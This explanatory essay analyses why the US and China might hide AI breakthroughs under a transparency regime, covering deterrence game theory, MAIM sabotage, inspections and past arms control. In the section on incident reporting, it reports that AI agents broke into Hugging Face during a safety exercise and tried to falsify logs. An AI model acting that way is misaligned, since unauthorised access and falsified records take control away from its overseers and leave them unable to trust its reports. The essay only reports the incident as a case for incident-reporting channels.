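# Incentives to conceal an AI breakthrough under a transparency regime

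## What is a transparency regime for AI, and what counts as a breakthrough?

A transparency regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement under which states regularly show one another specified facts about their AI development and let the other parties check them. No such agreement is known to bind the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Scholars have sketched how one might work, and the two governments have had a dialogue about AI risks since September 2026. Judgments about how well a regime would work still have to rely mostly on theory, the record of nuclear and biological arms control, and technical proposals that rival states have not put into practice.

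Such a regime is meant to reduce the fear of surprise. If each government can see roughly how far its rivals have got, none has to plan for the worst. But a government may report honestly for years, while its laboratories are about level with everybody else's, and then learn that one of them is close to a decisive capability, meaning one that would let a state impose its will on rivals before they could catch up or defend themselves. The government then has much more to lose by reporting honestly. Concealment, which means withholding or falsifying facts that the regime requires a state to disclose, may look like the better choice just when the other parties most need the truth.

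### What a state might disclose

A transparency regime could require governments to disclose whether projects exist, what the resulting systems can do, or how engineers build them. Some of these disclosures give away much more of an advantage than others. If a government declares that a laboratory is training a new model in a large data centre, a rival learns when and where to pay attention. If the government also shares test results, such as how often the model breaks into a well-defended computer network, the rival learns how worried to be. If it shares the code and the training recipe, the rival can build the same system and the laboratory loses its lead.

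A state could therefore agree to declare its projects and still refuse to discuss its methods. In practice the two are harder to separate, because inspectors who count chips and read power meters to confirm a project's size also pick up hints about how the laboratory works. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also expose secrets useful to an attacker.

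The parties must also decide whether they owe each other only a warning or accept a limit on what they may build. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 was a limit, since its members gave up all nuclear tests except underground ones. A duty to warn leaves each side free to build what it likes, as long as it tells the other. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability but still a useful one, because development can go on while surprise does less harm.

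A duty to warn gives states less reason to conceal a breakthrough than a cap does. Under a cap, the breakthrough may itself be a breach, in which case a government that reports it is admitting a violation. A duty to warn makes the breakthrough lawful and prohibits only the failure to report it. Reporting still has a disadvantage, because the warning gives rivals time to respond and a state that hoped to get ahead loses part of its advantage.

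### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described the fear that transparency ought to relieve. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

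It takes little hostility for the men to shoot, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose each man values parting quietly at 10, firing first at 6 and being shot at 0. If he thinks the other will fire with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) to him and firing is worth 6, so he fires once *p* exceeds 0.4. At 0.3, both men wait and leave unharmed. If a creak on the stairs raises *p* to 0.5, both try to fire first and someone is killed, although each would still prefer to part quietly.

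Transparency can lower *p*, by showing each side that the other is not preparing to strike, and it can make waiting less dangerous. If a man who wrongly waits has enough warning to take cover, he ends up with 4 instead of 0. Waiting is then worth 10 − 6*p*, and he holds his fire until *p* passes two-thirds, so the same creak on the stairs no longer leads to a shooting.

Between states with advanced AI, the fear takes a slightly different form, because the capability that a state fears may not exist yet. The state might use force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining it, which would be a preventive attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how real this danger is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most valuable tasks and works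 with some autonomy. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, since the attacker could never rehearse the operation and the defender has decoys, dispersal and other means of delivery. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not matter, because leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a disarming strike could still attack to prevent it. The two positions are compatible, and together they make a fair argument for transparency, because good information should reduce the fear if it is exaggerated.

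Sarah Kreps goes further in the same collection. She thinks the main danger is a long, uncertain period before such a system arrives, when states guess at each other's progress, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on the race staying transparent as it speeds up, which is not guaranteed.

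A sudden advance could start the cycle again even between states that have reported honestly, because their last reassuring declarations would be out of date. The rival's estimate of *p* would jump and it would have less time to take cover, so both of the benefits in the burglar example would be lost at once. The state with the advance would also fear a preventive attack. Mueller counts concealing facilities, like hardening them, among the ordinary defences against such an attack. A government might therefore stop reporting only to protect its laboratories, with no plan to use what they produce against anyone, and its rival could not easily tell that the motive was defensive.

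### A reference case

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, sets out a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. It relies on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The agreement forbids any training run (the long computation that produces a model) in either country above a set amount of compute, unless the run is declared before it starts and then monitored. Daley does not specify the threshold, and he sets no upper limit on the size of declared runs.

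In outline, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The strongest form of access is a challenge inspection, held at short notice at a site that another party suspects. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are.

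If a Chinese company declared a planned three-month run above the threshold, and the secretariat found that the chips' records matched the declaration, Washington would know that a large new model was probably three months away. It would not know how good the model would be or how the company was training it. If the company declared nothing, the monitors would have to rely on signatures, which are observable traces of an activity, such as power use, chip purchases or staff movements.

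Daley assumes that a bargain is available and does not try to prove it. He writes that reciprocal warning appeals to both sides if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up would outweigh any gain from concealment. If a large lead gave a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have no incentive to take part. For simplicity, he considers only two countries, although a working regime would need the help of other states that host chips and cloud services.

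The reference case describes a regime well in ordinary times, when neither party thinks the race is nearly over. Its assumptions leave out the hardest moment, when a state that signed on that understanding comes to believe its lead would last. The temptation to cheat, which is what a state expects to gain from secret development compared with what it would receive if caught, may then be quite different from what it was at signing.

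### What counts as a breakthrough

A breakthrough is an advance that sharply raises a state's AI capability before rivals can respond. The definition depends on response time because a large improvement that everybody can copy in a month changes little between states, while a smaller one may matter a great deal if rivals need two years to match it or protect themselves. Besides building a matching model, a rival may respond by repairing its computer networks, dispersing its forces, demanding an inspection or opening negotiations, and each of these takes a different length of time.

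A breakout is a dash from a permitted position to a prohibited or decisive capability, and the warning time is the interval between a rival's detection of the breakout and its completion. Suppose that an advance takes 120 days from start to finish. If rivals need 200 days to respond, it is a breakthrough even if they detect it on the first day. If they need 60 days, it is not a breakthrough, provided that they notice in time. Noticing on day 30 gives them 90 days of warning, which is enough, but noticing on day 100 gives them only 20. Early detection can therefore give rivals enough time only if their response takes no longer than the advance.

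Not every breakthrough is decisive. A state might leap ahead in designing new materials, for example, and still be unable to coerce anyone. But a rival has to judge whether a breakthrough is decisive quickly and from outside, perhaps knowing only that the state has declared the start of a large run.

The source of the advance also matters. Daley's agreement is best suited to a very large training run, because such a run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is complete.

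A breakthrough that comes from a new algorithm may not trigger a declaration. If researchers find a method that trains a model four times as efficiently, a run of 25 units of compute yields what used to take 100. With the threshold at 100, a laboratory could reach the capability the negotiators had in mind without breaking the rules or owing anyone a declaration. Daley argues more generally that efficiency gains change the relation between compute and capability, so a compliant run may produce the outcome the threshold was meant to catch. He adds that developers can obtain new capabilities without a new training run, by giving a finished model more compute while it works on a problem.

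AI that speeds up AI research differs from other advances because it changes how fast they arrive. If software does in a week what used to take a research team two months, a rival that based its expected response time on the old pace will be wrong. The danger arises when only one side has such tools, because if both have them, both respond faster and the gap between them may stay the same. There may also be no single event to declare, since the change could come from a series of modest improvements, each below the threshold.

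### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Existing arrangements are far more limited than the reference case. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the talks produced a proposal for a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

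Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the outcome similarly but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, added that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

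In November Bessent gave a little more detail. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. Each government could use what it learned to test its own models better without sharing the results.

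Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.

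The officials' dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. At the time of writing, no public account had surfaced showing that it took place or what it produced. The two presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

None of this is a transparency regime yet. Neither government has publicly committed to declaring training runs, reporting what its models can do, or letting the other check anything. Few observers expect that to change soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

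### Reporting an accident and reporting a lead

Even a well-run incident channel would cover only part of the problem. The experts VOA interviewed about it talked almost entirely about things going wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. Chan suggested accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shut down by a cyberattack that nobody ordered. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents and unexpected behaviour during research.

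A state has fairly good selfish reasons to report an accident. The victim may discover the intrusion anyway and mistake it for an attack. A state protects both itself and the victim if it calls promptly to say that the agent is its own, that it did not send the agent, and how to stop it. Both sides want the message to get through, but the victim still has to believe it, and Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

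The two sides' interests conflict when one has a lead to report. Nothing has gone wrong, and the rival may not know there is anything to ask about. The report helps the rival only if it comes early enough to act on, and an early report hurts the sender most because the rival can act on it. A government could answer the incident line at any hour, admit to every escaped agent, and say nothing about the most important system in its laboratories without breaking any promise that either side has made in public.

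The two duties do overlap in one case, when the agent that escapes belongs to a secret and unusually capable model. An honest account of the accident would then also reveal something about the government's lead. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which would have to include information of this kind. A government in that position might delay the call or describe the incident too vaguely to be of much use, and the channel would then not serve the purpose for which both sides wanted it.

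## Why would a state hide most when it is closest to a breakthrough?

A government close to a breakthrough may fear that its rivals will speed up their own work, steal its research or attack before the project is complete. Each fear grows as the project nears completion, even though the regime's rules and rewards stay the same.

### Rivals may speed up

A report of a breakthrough helps a rival even if it contains no technical detail. The rival's researchers learn that the breakthrough is possible, and its government gains a reason to pay for more chips. If the researchers were splitting their effort between five approaches and can guess from the report which one worked, they can drop the other four.

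Suppose a state expects to reach a new capability in six months and expects its rival to take twelve. If an honest report helps the rival get there in nine, the lead shrinks from six months to three. In an ordinary commercial race, the state's companies might lose some sales. The loss matters much more if the new systems can do AI research, because the state could have used them during those three months to move further ahead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead could become durable in this way. A government that agrees with Amodei will value secrecy more as it nears the breakthrough.

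The motive to hide a breakthrough is weaker if the rival would soon make the same breakthrough anyway. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a gap of months into a far larger one. There is no precedent to settle the matter, but a government that has just made a breakthrough will have more reason than usual to believe its lead could grow that much.

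### Rivals may steal the work

A finished AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy like any other file, getting the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Before a breakthrough there may be little worth stealing, because rivals have models of about the same quality. Afterwards the same theft could wipe out the leader's whole lead, and declaring the breakthrough would help a thief decide which laboratory to target and when.

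Some outsiders think such a theft would be fairly easy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a spy could get into the projects of most AI companies with one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories remarkably lax. These are judgments rather than measurements, but a government that shares them would hesitate to reveal what its laboratories have.

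Fear of theft also makes governments resist monitoring. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that there is little difference between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to reach a breakthrough first. An intruder who reads a laboratory's messages about a training run may be checking compliance or preparing to steal the weights, and the laboratory's security staff cannot tell which. They will therefore try to keep out all intruders, which also hides facts that the regime entitles the rival to know.

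Theft could also make concealment less rewarding. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A government that expected its secret to leak within weeks would gain less from a hidden project and might decide that the project did not justify breaching the agreement.

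### Rivals may attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not go ahead. They expect AI to revive the temptation to attack preventively, and they have built a theory of deterrence on it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The argument starts with a state whose rival is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may use it to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it will sabotage the project before either can happen. Each government can foresee this, so it should hesitate to start a project that its rivals would feel bound to disable.

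The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
- Saboteurs secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often.
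- Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
- Armed forces strike data centres or their power plants.
- The state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

A government could try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, while insiders and hackers could still get in.

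*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) both as a description of current relations between AI powers and as a policy to improve on. The description is better read as a forecast, because the paper cites no case of one state sabotaging another's AI project. Its nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant.

If the forecast is right, a government could provoke an attack by honestly reporting a breakthrough. According to AI Frontiers, a state would then be likely to spread false information to look less advanced than it is. This would undermine deterrence but be rational for a state that wanted to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to encourage openness instead, because it gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would spare ordinary data centres from attack by mistake.

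Inspections could protect a state at one stage and endanger it at another. While the state has only ordinary data centres, letting inspectors see them protects it. Once it has a project that its rivals have sworn to destroy, inspections would confirm to those rivals that the target exists.

How seriously a government should take the danger of preventive war is disputed. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and the United States and China seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Even so, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to deny a rival a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's systems were clearly undergoing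 an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI. An honest declaration is one of the few things that could make this clear to other governments, so the government that complied most fully might face the greatest danger.

### Would rivals really carry out the threat?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer states to deter advanced AI development altogether. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the theory with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds several unmet. The first unmet condition is a clear red line, a threshold that a state must not cross if it wants to avoid attack.

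Dan Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly, so a government could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already in coding agents' work for AI engineers. MIRI also doubts that rivals could respond in time, since some people expect the last stage to go very quickly. A model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too, so a line that covers dangerous projects would also cover much ordinary development.

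AI researchers also disagree about such lines. Some participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supported a red line for autonomous research and others did not, and even supporters saw practical problems. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people worry about. For instance, a rule that a person must approve every experiment would be easy to check, but a laboratory could satisfy it by paying someone to click a button.

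MIRI's other main doubt is whether sabotage would work. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped either, though the analyst concedes that the sample was small. A delay may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world afterward. Its rivals might then have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

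Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

The threat also depends on what rivals believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of it. They expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state can build.

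Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Judges likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections put months to years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because it would show that the rival is serious, make racing less attractive and push developers towards less dangerous methods.

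Their answer on red lines reasonably explains how vague threats restrain people, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to report a breakthrough. If the government does not know where the line is, it cannot know whether an honest report will bring an inspection team or a cyberattack. It may therefore hide advances that its rivals would have tolerated.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a state hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency, others will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. This claim is too confident, because a state that only feared sabotage might do the same.

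Even if the critics' doubts about sabotage are right, a government still has good reason to hide its project from saboteurs who can only slow it down. A three-month delay would not prevent the breakthrough, but it would use up half of a six-month lead.

### When cheating pays

A government may have all these motives and still comply if it would lose enough by getting caught. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this choice mathematically. The model is about weapons, so it applies here only if a secret AI project is treated as a form of arming.

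The model has two states. One can arm, and the other, the watcher, can only look for signs of arming and respond. In each period they divide something worth 1, which stands for whatever they dispute. The steps are as follows:

1. The watcher either takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sabotage, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers the other state a share. A costly action ends the game.
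2. The other state accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects, a costly conflict follows.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms, at a cost of *k*.
4. The investment succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once and gives the state a stronger position, worth *W* in total.
5. If the investment fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. If it detects nothing, the game continues and the state can try again.

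Both states value a payoff in the next period slightly less than the same payoff today. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor.

Under an arms control deal, the watcher offers the other state a larger share as long as it sees no arming. If it catches the other state cheating, it withdraws the offer and both get what they would have received without a deal, which is worth *V* to the cheater. By avoiding arming and conflict, the two states together gain a surplus, *S*. This is also the most the watcher can offer for good behaviour, since it would do better to end the deal than to offer more.

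A deal without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

The right-hand side is the state's expected net gain from cheating. With probability λ it gets *W* instead of *V*, one period later, and it uses up *k* on the attempt. The left-hand side is its expected loss. The state loses the reward if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows that it armed, or if the arming fails and the watcher notices, so the probability of losing the reward is λ + τ(1 − λ).

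This example of how the condition behaves uses invented numbers, not Coe and Vaynman's. Let δ be 0.99, so that the whole stream of future shares is worth 100. If the deal collapses into conflict, the state that could arm gets 30 (*V*), the watcher gets 50, and the conflict destroys the remaining 20 (*S*). Arming costs 0.1 per attempt, and success would give the state 95 of the 100, which is close to a decisive capability.

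If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, the temptation is 0.99 × 0.05 × 65 − 0.1, or about 3.1. The expected loss is 19.8 × (0.05 + 0.95τ), which reaches 3.1 when τ is about 11%. The watcher therefore needs to catch only one failed attempt in nine. The requirement rises steeply as success becomes likelier:

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Temptation to cheat | Detection chance needed (τ) |
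|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 11% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 24% |
| 20% | 12.8 | 56% |
| 30% | 19.2 | 96% |
| 40% | 25.6 | Even 100% is too low |

Above the limit of about 31%, the state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because its chance of finishing first is high enough.

This explains more exactly why a state might hide most when it is closest to a breakthrough. Suppose monitors have a 30% chance of noticing a secret project in any period. With these numbers, they can deter cheating until the project's chance of success passes about 12%. A state whose researchers are far from a breakthrough would comply. If an unexpected result then raised its chance of success to 20%, it would cheat, even though the monitoring had not changed.

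The chance of detection needed to deter a state also depends on how much it would gain from success. If the chance of success is 20%, deterrence requires a 56% chance of detection when success is worth 95 to the state, but only 12% when it is worth 60, a useful gain but far short of domination. A government is therefore much harder to deter if it believes that the capability will be decisive, whether or not it is right.

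The condition also helps answer Rehman's objection. Sabotage alone is a weak punishment, because a cheater that loses only its secret project ends up roughly where it would have been had it never started. A state that has been receiving something valuable for its compliance has more to lose if it is caught.

In AI, both leading powers could cheat. Coe and Vaynman cover this case in their online appendix, where the same surplus has to be enough to keep both states from cheating. Suppose each state would get 40 after a breakdown, and arming has a 5% chance of a success worth 95. If only one state could arm, a detection chance of about 9% would be enough to deter it. If both could, each would have to face a detection chance of about 23%.

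### Does a sudden breakthrough change the result?

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring gives the watcher no military advantage, the two states can always find a level of monitoring that supports a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The monitoring never has to be perfect. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where even certain detection fails.

The difference comes from the length of a period. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, in which arming has only a small chance of success, so that the watcher can react quickly. Their proof lets λ and *k* become as small as necessary. The temptation to cheat then shrinks towards zero, but the expected loss does not, because the state still risks losing *S* if the watcher detects the cheating. Some imperfect level of detection is therefore always enough to deter cheating.

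In practice, a period lasts about as long as the watcher needs to notice something and respond. Suppose this takes six months and a secret project has a 20% chance of succeeding in that time. The watcher then needs a 56% chance of detecting it. If the watcher could respond in three months, the project's chance of succeeding first would fall to about 11%, and the required chance of detection to about 26%. With monitoring of the same quality, a 56% chance of detection over six months is about 33% over three, which is more than the 26% needed. A faster response can therefore save a deal without better monitoring.

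A breakthrough makes this assumption less plausible almost by definition. In the earlier example of an advance that takes 120 days, λ could be close to 1 if the watcher needs 200 days to respond, far above the limit of 31%. If the watcher needs only 60 days, a project that starts from nothing has almost no chance of finishing within the first period, so the assumption holds at first. It fails later if nobody notices the project until fewer than 60 days remain.

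The time the watcher needs also depends on how it responds. It may be able to launch a prepared cyberattack within days, but building a matching system could take years. If recursion takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a watcher that is ready to use sabotage may have time for several responses, in which case Coe and Vaynman's result is encouraging. A watcher that relies on catching up may not have time for even one. The quickest responses also tend to be the most likely to start a war.

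Coe and Vaynman argue that even a slow response need not prevent a deal. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn immediately that the other state was arming and respond just as slowly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. This argument is persuasive if the watcher would have waited for signs of arming anyway, but weaker if it would otherwise have attacked at the outset, because the deal then gives the other state a chance to arm that it would not have had.

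In the invented example, if arming has a 40% chance of success and the watcher is certain to notice it, the state can expect 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.1, or about 56, from trying to arm. But the watcher can get 50 by going straight to conflict, so it will never leave the other state more than 50 of the 100. No offer would satisfy both, and the watcher would be tempted to attack first.

Three further assumptions fit AI poorly:

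- Both states know the value of λ, and the only secret is whether one of them is arming. In AI, the state with the breakthrough may be the only one that knows its chances have jumped. Its rival would go on offering the old reward and relying on the old monitoring.
- Everyone learns at once when arming succeeds. A government could keep a finished AI system secret and go on collecting the rewards of the deal while it decided how to use the system.
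- The watcher never mistakes innocent activity for arming. AI Frontiers gives the example of a country that buys large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud service and looks as if it were racing ahead. If honest states sometimes suffer punishment by mistake, they have less reason to stay honest.

None of this rules out a deal, but applying the hopeful result to a sudden breakthrough requires evidence that rivals could respond in time.

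### When inspection is itself a danger

Monitoring can harm the state that submits to it by revealing where it is vulnerable to attack. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason why states so rarely agree to control arms. For instance, an inspector who confirms the size of an AI training run may also see the cooling equipment and the power supply. Hendrycks's escalation ladder includes open cyberattacks on both.

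A deal with inspections must therefore let the inspecting state see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Many levels of access will meet both requirements if inspections reveal little that is useful in war, but there may be none if they reveal a great deal.

The severity of the problem depends partly on what the states agree to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small, could go on at many military bases, and is easy to disguise as tests of conventional explosives, so inspectors would have to look almost everywhere. A limit on large training runs is more like the ban on production, while a limit on new algorithms is more like the ban on weapons work because inspectors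 would have to look into researchers' ordinary work.

How much an inspection reveals also depends on who owns the site. Inspectors learn little about a country's defences from a civilian company in a country with a free press, but they may learn much more at a military site in a secretive state. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. If a government moved its best laboratory to a military site as a breakthrough approached, inspectors would see other secrets there too, and the government would find inspections harder to accept just when rivals most wanted them.

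Coe and Vaynman find the problem throughout the history of arms control, including the inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not trust Germany without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each country's spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These cases are good evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety rather than as a representative sample.

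Secrecy does not prove that a state is cheating. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman also find that, without a deal, the state that can arm will keep inspectors out even though everyone already knows it is arming. It does so only to avoid giving its rival an advantage in a conflict.

A state that has accepted inspections can also break the agreement by expelling the inspectors and racing to build what it forbids. Expelling them alerts the watcher at once, so the state loses the head start that a secret project might have given it, but the watcher can no longer strike while it has inspectors inside. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal must be attractive enough to prevent both this and secret cheating.

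Suppose inspections would raise the watcher's payoff in a conflict from 50 to 60. The watcher will keep the deal only if its share is worth at least 60, which leaves at most 40 for the inspected state. If a dash has a 5% chance of success in the first period, refusing inspections and trying is worth about 33 to the inspected state, so a share of 40 is enough for it to accept inspections. If the chance is 20%, refusing is worth about 43, and 40 is no longer enough. The deal fails even if the inspectors would have caught every secret attempt.

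A state that openly ends its transparency at least warns its rival on the first day, but the rival still cannot tell whether the state is racing for a breakthrough or acting defensively.

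## When would a state gain more by revealing its lead?

A leading state may hide its lead for fear that rivals will speed up, steal its work or attack. But a secret lead cannot deter rivals or win concessions from them. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied this trade-off for secret weapons, and their work is a useful test of the claim that a leading state always hides its lead.

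Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish ordinary weapons from what they call clandestine capabilities. A tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a clandestine capability may not, because it depends on a weakness that the enemy could fix. For example, a state that can disable a rival's missiles through a software flaw can deter the rival only by telling it so, and the rival may then find the flaw and repair it. The state could refuse to explain how the attack works, but the rival may think the state is bluffing.

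Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states can have good reason to reveal secret capabilities, at least in long peacetime rivalries, though most scholars had concluded otherwise. They expect the decision to depend on whether the state has other ways to achieve the same effect and on how well the rival could respond.

Concealment makes most sense when a capability is irreplaceable and easy to counter. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States did not hint at the programme, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

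A state loses least by revealing a capability when it has alternatives and its rival would struggle to respond. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted messages to show that Moscow was lying. This revealed that the Americans could listen to Soviet air defences, but they had other ways of doing so. Green and Long add that new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and that their air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

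In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, Long explained that timing also matters. In a major war, a state will use the capability. In a crisis, it can reveal it to make a rival back down, but the rival may fix the weakness that the capability exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in a long peacetime rivalry, where a state can influence what its rival builds and lock in the gain. An AI breakthrough might feel more like a crisis. A state that revealed one in exchange for a promise its rival could later break might give up its lead for a short reprieve.

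### American submarine hunting

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at finding these submarines. American leaders had few other sources that could warn them as well of Soviet preparations for a major war, and they expected the Soviets to fix the vulnerability fairly easily if they understood it. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States guarded the capability closely.

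John Walker and other spies in the US Navy then gave the secret to the Soviet Union, though not to the public. The Soviets radically changed their submarine programme, building missiles with a much longer range and keeping the submarines closer to home, where their own forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover some of its lost advantage.

By the 1980s American officials had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, however much they knew about American methods. The navy's leaders began to talk about the capability much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb.

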